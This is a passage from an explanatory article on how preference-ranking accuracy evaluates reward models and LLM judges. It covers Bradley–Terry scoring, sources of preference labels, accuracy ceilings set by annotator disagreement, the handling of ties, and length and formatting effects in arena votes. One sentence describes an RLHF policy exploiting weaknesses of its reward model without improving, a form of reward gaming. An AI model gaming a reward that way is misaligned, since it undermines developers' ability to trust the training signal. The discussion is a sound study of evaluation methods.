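# What preference-ranking accuracy measures about a judge of AI outputs

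## Judges, preference pairs and the accuracy score

A judge of AI outputs is any system that scores or compares a language model's answers. Developers use judges because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect, and because many requests to a chatbot, such as for an email, an explanation or a poem, have no answer key. Two kinds are common. A reward model learns from human comparisons to give each answer a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to pick the best of two or more answers. Developers usually grade both kinds by preference-ranking accuracy (accuracy for short), which is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks the answer that people picked.

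Preference-ranking accuracy is measured on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer somebody preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the user's choice.

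### Selecting answers and training models

The model whose answers the judge scores is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. The simplest use of a judge leaves the policy as it is. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to a prompt *x* from the policy, scores each one, and keeps the answer with the highest score *r*:

$$y_{\text{kept}} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_j)$$

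The other use changes the policy itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets them out. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally they let the policy generate answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity they maximize is

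$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy π for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far π has moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty guards against a policy that exploits weaknesses of the reward model without getting any better.

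RLHF is now only one part of the training a model receives after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Preferences cover what the other two methods don't. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the typical cases of judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

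### From comparisons to scores

People supply comparisons, while best-of-n and RLHF both need a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

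A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of three about 95%. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 is only good or bad relative to another answer's score.

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and fit it with a new output layer that produces a single number. They then adjust it to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where *y_c* is the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one:

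$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss approaches zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one. It is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and keeps growing as the rejected answer's score rises further above the chosen answer's, so training penalizes a large mistake more than a small one.

An LLM judge needs no such fitting. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to prompt one: show it two answers and ask which is better, ask it to grade a single answer, or give it a reference solution to grade against. The paper also reports that the order of the answers affects the verdict. On a deliberately hard test with near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts across the two orders in only 65% of cases. To address this, the paper proposes running every comparison in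 both orders and declaring a winner only if the same answer wins both times.

### What the accuracy formula counts

For a reward model and a set of *N* preference pairs, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big\{\, r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i}) \,\big\}$$

where the indicator **1** equals one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it in a slightly different way: the judge must order two answers as a "ground truth reward" would order them, meaning the unknown function that human preferences supposedly reflect. Nobody has access to that function. A benchmark puts its labels where the function should be, and much depends on whether the labels deserve the place.

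Here is the calculation for five invented pairs.

| Pair | Chosen answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Gap | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a capital city, right or wrong | 2.1 | 0.3 | +1.8 | correct |
| Two drafts of an email | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 | correct |
| Two poems about a goldfish | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | correct |
| Two summaries that differ by one comma | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | error |
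| A safe drug dose and one ten times too high | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | error |

Three of the five gaps are positive, so the accuracy is 60%. Dividing every score by 100 reduces the gap on the capital city from 1.8 to 0.018, and the corresponding Bradley–Terry probability from 86% to just over 50%. The judge now barely separates a right answer from a wrong one, but the accuracy is still 60% because every gap keeps its sign. The average training loss does change, falling from 0.84 to 0.69, the value for a judge that gives every answer the same score. It improves because the judge is no longer so badly wrong about the dose. The size of the gaps also affects how fast a policy learns.

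Another limitation is that accuracy gives every mistake equal weight. In the last two rows, misjudging the pair with a misplaced comma lowers the judge's score as much as misjudging the pair with a tenfold overdose. A second judge that got the dose right and the poems wrong would also score 60%, but most people would much rather use it.

### Where the labels come from

Arena votes are the most public source of preference pairs. On an arena website, users type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which users could keep chatting until they could pick a winner, or press "tie" or "both are bad", and learned the models' names only after voting. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The operators also fit a Bradley–Terry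 model to the votes, but it gives each language model a single strength, whereas a reward model scores each answer.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons labelled by more than 6,400 paid annotators in 77 countries and regions, with three to five people on each pair. Annotators marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. An accuracy score ignores this strength of preference. The team kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. It also excluded pairs that averaged out to a draw from reward model training. The labels depend on the instructions, which for code, for example, required annotators to consider whether a snippet had enough comments. They may also depend on the employer, since ratings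 from one contractor's annotators clustered around "better", while those from another's, who handled the multilingual prompts, clustered around a draw. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though easier prompts could also explain it.

Some preference pairs are built from community upvotes, which people cast without intending to label data. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023) contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. Its creators caution that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

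The remaining source uses correctness instead of preference. A developer takes one correct answer and some incorrect ones, and labels the correct one "chosen". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, because they considered preference labels too subjective to serve as a target. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, except in the Ties domain.

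| Domain | Prompts | The right answer | The wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | accurate, according to two language models | contain factual errors, some of them written to order |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | matches the majority answer of several models, with a manual check | do not match it |
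| Safety | 450 | declines a request that a rubric rules out | comply |
| Focus | 495 | responds to the prompt | respond to a subtly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | any of several equally good answers, such as a color of the rainbow | plainly incorrect |

A score against arena votes, paid annotations or upvotes measures agreement with visitors to one website, a contractor's staff following written guidelines, or Reddit users, respectively. A score on RewardBench 2 measures how well a judge detects errors, though some of its labels also depend on other models' or people's judgments. In the Factuality domain, a response counts as accurate if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both labeled it accurate. Disagreement between the two models eliminated about 30% of the candidate items. The Safety labels depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the rubric.

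A judge's accuracy at spotting errors can differ from its agreement with human preferences. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks, one of which uses human preferences from Chatbot Arena. One model scored 89% on the original RewardBench, about 73% on RewardBench 2 and 63% on the arena preferences. Across all 17, scores on RewardBench 2 and the arena preferences had a correlation of 0.89, but this figure includes three models that the team deliberately trained on labels with chosen and rejected swapped. Two of these took the bottom two places on every benchmark, which raises the correlation. The third scored only 41% on RewardBench 2 but 62% on the arena preferences, level with the normally trained models. Among the other 14, the published scores correlate at only about 0.46. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the sample is small and the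 arena scores all lie within four points of one another. Still, among competent judges, skill at spotting errors looks like a rather poor guide to agreement with arena voters.

### Chance levels and ties

Random guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% in RewardBench 2's format, where the judge has to pick the one right answer out of four, so 60% is a better result there than on pairs. As a rough conversion, a judge that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time would rank it above all three wrong ones only 51% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent.

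Scores far below chance are also informative. The worst of the reward models trained on swapped labels scored 6% on RewardBench 2 and 22% on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Reversing all its choices on the pairs would give it a score of 78%, almost exactly what the same training recipe achieves with unswapped labels. The model had learned as much about the answers as the models trained normally, but it scored badly because its training labels and the benchmark's labels expressed opposite preferences.

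Ties can change a score even more than the number of answers does. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 arena votes. GPT-4 and the voters agreed 64% of the time when ties counted as a third possible verdict, and 87% when ties were excluded. Chance agreement also rose, from 33% to 50%. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the comparisons, and GPT-4 had agreed with the voters on only about a quarter of those. They included cases where the voter saw no difference and cases where GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. The team counted those inconsistencies as ties, so excluding ties also removed some of the judge's own failures from the score.

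How ties are counted can even change which judge scores higher. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with a method that judges answers by the separate pieces of information in them. GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It picked the answer the human preferred more often than the other method did (2,298 times against 1,862), but it also picked the answer the human rejected more often (1,102 times against 817). GPT-4.1 is therefore the better judge by the number of human winners identified, but it scores lower, 68% against 70%, if only comparisons where both the human and the judge named a winner count.

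Benchmarks differ in how they handle ties. When an LLM judge grades answers one at a time, RewardBench 2 gives it half a point if the right answer shares the top grade with one wrong answer. In the Ties domain, a judge must place every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it earns further credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Benchmarks rarely take the size of such gaps into account. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests LLM judges, drops the Ties domain because it does not fit a format where the judge picks one answer of four, and reserves another 500 prompts for development. Accuracy figures that two papers report for RewardBench 2 may therefore cover different sets of questions.

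Even with the format fixed, accuracy depends on which pairs are chosen. According to the Stanford dataset's documentation, one model trained across all 18 forums should reach 72–73% overall, but anywhere from 65% to 80% on a single forum. Strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, so the documentation advises against reporting a single number and recommends a curve that shows accuracy at each level of vote advantage.

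Accuracy depends on the judge, the group of labelers and the set of pairs. It also doesn't show why a judge preferred an answer. On the question about the South African president, a judge could put GPT-4's answer first because it names the right man, because it is longer, or because it ends with a courteous warning, and it would get full credit in each case. So when a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, that figure doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the things that make an answer helpful.

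## How disagreement between people limits the score

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, no judge can match all of them. Suppose 70% of labelers would prefer answer A to answer B, and a benchmark records the choice of one labeler at random. A judge that picks A has a 70% chance of matching the label, and no judge can have a higher chance on this pair, however well it evaluates the answers.

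### Deriving the ceiling

If a share *p* of labelers prefers output A in a pair, the highest expected accuracy a judge can reach on that pair, *m*, is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The highest expected accuracy on a benchmark is the average of *m* over its pairs.

Most datasets don't reveal *m*, because they hold only one label per pair. Researchers more often publish an agreement rate *a*, which they measure on a smaller set of pairs that several people labeled. Two labelers agree when both choose A or both choose B, so

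$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

For a 70–30 split, this comes to 58%. Solving for *m* gives

$$m = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

This works for a single pair. For a whole benchmark, the average agreement rate only gives a range:

$$\bar{a} \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2\bar{a}-1}}{2}$$

The lower limit holds because *a* is a weighted average of *m* and 1 − *m*, so it can't exceed *m*, the larger of the two. The upper limit holds because the square root is concave, so for a given average agreement, the average of *m* is highest when every pair has the same split.

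Two imaginary benchmarks, each with 73% agreement between labelers, show how much the best possible score can vary. In one, labelers are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. The best judge gets every unanimous pair right and half of the others, for a score of 73%. In the other, labelers split 84–16 on every pair, and the best judge scores 84%.

| Average agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
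|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |

The calculation assumes that labelers choose independently, that they can't declare a tie, and that the agreement rate and the benchmark's labels come from the same population and the same kind of pairs. It also assumes that the judge has no information about the person behind each label. A judge with information about individual users, as in Personalized RewardBench, could do better. The ceiling is an expected value, so a judge can exceed it by chance on a small benchmark. Reward models have a further limit, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

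### How often people agree

Published agreement rates mostly lie between 60% and 85%, but the studies compared different groups of people on different tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), hired labelers and the researchers both compared summaries of Reddit posts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) checked crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers against those of Anthropic researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 40 contractors. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Two newer benchmarks, *RMB* (2024) and *HREF* (2024), also report agreement rates. *RMB* tests reward models and used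 students as annotators, while *HREF* tests how well models follow instructions and has four annotations per pair.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers with researchers | 77% | excluded |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% | not stated separately |
| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers with each other | 72% | not stated separately |
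| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | excluded, along with the weakest preferences |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training labelers with each other | 72.6% | not stated |
| Ouyang and colleagues | a separate group of labelers with each other | 77.3% | not stated |
| Zheng and colleagues | labelers with each other, first question | 81% | excluded |
| Zheng and colleagues | labelers with each other, first question | 63% | counted as a third verdict |
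| *RMB* | students with each other | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness | not stated |
| *HREF* | each annotator with the others | 67.0% | not stated |

The two 63% figures measure different things. The MT-Bench figure includes ties, so the range in the previous table doesn't apply to it. Bai and colleagues' figure has no ties, but it compares two groups. By the same weighted-average argument, the highest possible score on crowdworkers' labels is still at least 63%, but the upper limit of 75.5% no longer holds, because each group could be almost unanimous and still differ from the other. The sample was also small, about 320 pairs, and probably harder than usual, since the team's reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

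Agreement also depends on how similar the answers are. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RL-trained policy. At 65% agreement, the ceiling lies between 65% and 77%. Best-of-n and RLHF both rely on comparisons between answers from one policy, so the ceiling may be lower in use than on a benchmark that mixes answers from strong and weak models.

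InstructGPT shows that an accuracy figure may reveal little about the room for improvement. Its reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time, while those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If both figures treat ties the same way, the ceiling on accuracy with such labels lies between 73% and 84%. The reward models may have been almost at that ceiling or more than ten points below it.

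Raw percentages also include agreement by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistent LLM judges are, gives MT-Bench's human labelers 82.7% agreement but an alpha of 0.478. With two equally popular options, that alpha would correspond to about 74% agreement, so the two figures were probably calculated with different treatments of ties. The study also puts GPT-4's agreement with people at 67.1%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. The human figure of 82.7% is instead close to their rate without ties. GPT-4's apparent shortfall may therefore come from comparing a rate that includes ties with one that excludes them.

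### Why a judge can outscore the average annotator

If people split 70–30 on every pair, two people agree 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The judge scores 12 points higher than the average annotator without knowing anything the annotators don't, because it never sides with the minority.

This is probably part of why GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's labelers more often (85%) than they agreed with each other (81%), with ties excluded. The ceiling there is between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4 may have been close to it. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because excluding ties also excludes its inconsistent verdicts. On *HREF*, the best automatic method scored 67.4%, just above the human figure of 67.0%.

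The effect is larger in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency. In one study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers, with an average of 5.2 ratings per answer. OpenAI's o3 model, as the judge, matched the workers' average rating with an alpha of 0.583, while individual workers matched the average of the other workers with an alpha of only 0.320. The team took this as support for the LLM judge, and they tended to side with o3 when they reviewed the disagreements. o3 may well have known more than the workers about some topics. But a consistent judge with average opinions would also score higher than most individuals on this measure, because individuals' quirks and lapses lower their agreement with the average.

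Predicting which answer most people will prefer is a skill, but it includes predicting their mistakes. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet noticed that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A judge that learned to favor answers with broken links would have become more accurate on those labels.

### Majority labels and discarded pairs

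Benchmark designers can raise the ceiling by collecting several labels per pair and using the majority's choice. They can also drop the pairs on which people disagree. Here is what happens if every pair splits 70–30:

| Label used in the benchmark | Pairs kept | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 100% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 78% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 84% |
| Unanimous choice of three, other pairs dropped | 37% | 93% |

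The same judge, always picking the popular answer, would score from 70% to 93%. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar gain in practice when they took the most common choice of three labelers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate answers to 100 prompts on a slider. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters or chance. The correlation was 0.24 for one rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine.

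Majority labels change what accuracy measures. When each label comes from one person, a judge that picks the less popular side of a 51–49 pair still has a 49% chance of matching the label. With perfect majority labels, that choice is always marked wrong, just as it would be on a 99–1 pair. If divided pairs are dropped, accuracy measures whether the judge recognizes the cases that are clear to people. *RMB* checked its AI judges on a "golden set" where all three annotators agreed, and the judges matched those labels 76% to 98% of the time. Those scores don't show how the judges handle pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

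Filtering ratings can also make labelers look more reliable than they are. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect, of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They calculated it after removing outlying ratings and pairs on which annotators were divided, and they acknowledge that this contributed to the result. If five annotators chose between only two options, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar ratings would make even random choices look unanimous. HelpSteer3's scale has six levels of preference and no tie, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Because the kappa measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept, it can't be converted into a ceiling on a judge's accuracy against new labels.

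The dataset paper *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how a ceiling calculation can easily go wrong. Five professional designers compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs on each of nine criteria. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues wanted the leave-one-out accuracy, which is how often a single designer agrees with the majority of the other four. Instead, they divided the larger number of votes for each pair by five and averaged the results to get a "ceiling" of 74.1%.

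That formula compares each designer with a majority that includes their own vote. On a 3–2 pair, three of the five designers agree with the majority, so the formula gives 60%. A true leave-one-out score compares each designer with only the other four, who are tied 2–2 when the designer is in the majority and favor the opposite answer 3–1 when the designer is a dissenter. Counting a tie as half, the score on such a pair is 30%. Scores on the other pairs don't change, and the overall figure falls from 74.1% to about 60%. Five designers flipping coins would get 68.75% from the original formula, although no judge can expect more than 50% against coin flips.

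A judge can score above the corrected 60%, because that figure describes an average designer. The vote splits imply that two designers agree 57.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on single labels at no more than 69.5%. Against the majority vote of five, the ceiling could be as high as 83%. The published 74.1% is therefore too high a ceiling for single labels and may be too low for majority labels. Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 78% probably indicates an error such as leaked test data, but an excellent judge might exceed 78% on majority labels without such an error. Their own small model scored 61.1%, which is 13 points below the paper's figure for a human designer but roughly level with the corrected figure.

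### Careless labels and differences of taste

A 70–30 split can arise in at least two ways. Everyone might prefer A after a careful reading, but many people skim. Or 70% of people might firmly prefer A while 30% firmly prefer B. The ceiling on accuracy is 70% either way. Collecting more labels will reveal an answer that everyone would accept if the split comes from careless labeling, but only the more common preference if people's tastes differ.

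One label per pair can't distinguish these cases. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make a related point with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each prompt its own noise level *q*:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

A gap of one with a noise level of one gives a probability of 73%, and so does a gap of three with a noise level of three. A small difference that people see clearly therefore looks the same in the data as a large difference that they judge erratically. Asking the same people again would help, since careless labelers would change their choices more often than people with firm tastes. But Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. usually collected only one label per comparison, to save money or get more comparisons labeled.

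Some disagreement disappears with more effort. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of HelpSteer3, the weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. Stiennon and colleagues reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they discussed together. On MT-Bench, labelers who saw a contrary verdict from GPT-4 were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. People may sometimes have been deferring to a reviewer, a colleague or a machine, so these gains don't measure only how much disagreement came from carelessness.

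Other disagreements come from how people weigh different qualities. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Labelers who agree that an answer is helpful but risky may still disagree about whether it is better than a dull, safe one. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) call influences like this, which affect a label but don't appear in the data, "hidden context." Khorasani and colleagues, citing work by Zhang and colleagues on diverging preferences, add that unclear instructions are another source of uncertainty. Length and formatting may also sway some labelers more than others. Preferences also depend on the medium. Broukhim and colleagues found that people who read two answers and people who heard them spoken preferred the same one, on average,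 for only 53 of 100 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether their designers split into rival factions by looking for circular majorities, where most designers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings would produce circles on 21% of prompts, and the designers produced them on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The team concluded that the designers share a weak common taste with individual noise, and that this "rules out" rival factions. That conclusion is too strong, because two factions with opposite tastes would produce no circles at all. Among five designers, one faction would have at least three members, and its ranking would win every comparison. The low rate does count against pure randomness and against some arrangements of three or more factions.

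Removing labelers who often disagree with the rest makes sense only if they are careless, and even then it may not help. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding such labelers did not improve their reward model. If the dissenters have considered views, removing them raises the highest achievable score but makes the benchmark less representative. Ouyang and colleagues add that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest that developers might want to give a minority group's preferences more weight for text that particularly affects that group.

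### What one score represents when people are divided

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even if people are split about it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley–Terry training minimizes the gap between the probabilities implied by the scores and the shares of people who prefer each answer. The gap is the KL divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often they appear in the data. The match is exact only if one score per answer can reproduce all the shares.

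On an isolated pair with a 70–30 split, the best gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap reflects how many people prefer an answer, not how much better they think it is. An answer that everyone finds slightly better will therefore get a larger lead than one that 70% of people love and 30% hate.

With more than two answers, the fitted scores can contradict the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, using a result that Siththaranjan and colleagues had applied to RLHF. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the training comparisons.

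Suppose a user asks for feedback on a short story and there are three possible replies: blunt, balanced and vague. The rankings from best to worst are blunt, balanced, vague for 55% of the labelers and balanced, vague, blunt for the other 45%. If the training data compares every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Reply | Average chance of beating another reply | Majority contests won |
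|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 55% | 2 |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 1 |
| Vague | 22.5% | 0 |

The reward model ranks the balanced reply first, although 55% of people prefer the blunt one to it. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a tendency to favor compromise answers over polarizing ones, and note the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. Many people would still consider the balanced reply a sensible choice here, since nobody ranks it last. But the reward model matches only 45% of labels on the blunt–balanced pair, along with 55% on blunt–vague and 100% on balanced–vague, for an average of 66.7%. Ranking the blunt reply first would raise this to 70%, which is the ceiling. So a perfectly trained reward model can fall short of the ceiling even when a single ranking would reach it.

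Converting the labels to majority votes before training changes the winner to the blunt reply, because the training then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). Changing the set of alternatives can also change the winner. If the vague reply never appeared in the training comparisons, the balanced reply would lose its easy wins and score below the blunt one, even though no one's opinion had changed.

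## Length and formatting in arena votes

A judge can match people's choices without recognizing what makes an answer helpful, as long as people tend to choose answers with a visible feature the judge can detect. Length and formatting are obvious candidates, and arenas have collected enough votes to test whether either influences people's choices. In June 2026, Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, reported more than 82 million total votes and over 10 million monthly users.

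### Who votes and which votes count

Arena voters choose the answer they prefer, with no instructions about what makes an answer better, because Chiang and colleagues thought it would be difficult to set a consistent rubric for so many people. They typically vote after a single exchange. Anyone can vote, as often as they like, and Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

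Arena's operators decide which models are compared and which votes to keep. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), new and leading models may appear more often than others, and the ranking calculation reweights the votes to compensate. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters. One removes some of the very common prompts, and with them about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the user tries to identify the model, and a third removes users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

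Since May 2026 the leaderboards have also included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into a comparison partway through. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, and it now corrects for both biases. Filters can catch careless or dishonest votes, but not the vote of someone who reads both answers and sincerely prefers the one with more bold text.

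### How style control works

Style control grew out of a correction for an LLM judge. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily its scores move. The baseline model scored only 22.9% against its own normal answers when they told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. They then fit a regression with three terms to the judge's verdicts:

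$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{length})}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The first term is the model's general strength compared with the baseline. The second is the effect of the length difference, which the tanh function flattens so that a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The third allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. After fitting all three, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. The baseline model's score then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

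The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). The arena ranking had no length correction at the time, so the result suggests that length influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than the voters'. It does not show how much length influenced the voters.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to the votes themselves. LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, already gave each model a strength β in a Bradley–Terry model. Style control adds a term for each measured feature *f* of the two answers:

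$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f\Big), \qquad z_f = \text{standardized}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by a third, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 2%. Standardizing puts the features on a common scale, so γ is the change in the log-odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. The regression estimates β and γ together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only β.

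Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249. That multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. Lists, headers and bold text had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. After LMSYS adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

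According to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. But Arena's search leaderboard went back to the ranking without style control in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. The corrections for the left-hand answer and for the familiar company are extra terms in the same regression.

Other arenas control for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds loading time to length and formatting, and *MedArena* (2026), where the voters are clinicians, adds whether an answer contains citations. Few people would consider loading time part of an answer's quality, but a clinician might well want citations. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

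### Bold text, length and vocabulary in French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied a wider range of features on Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. They analyzed 137,293 votes in French, leaving out ties. Since 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, they reconstructed the text that was on the screen when each user voted. They measured five kinds of formatting, as well as length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

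The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. All the figures account for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
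| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

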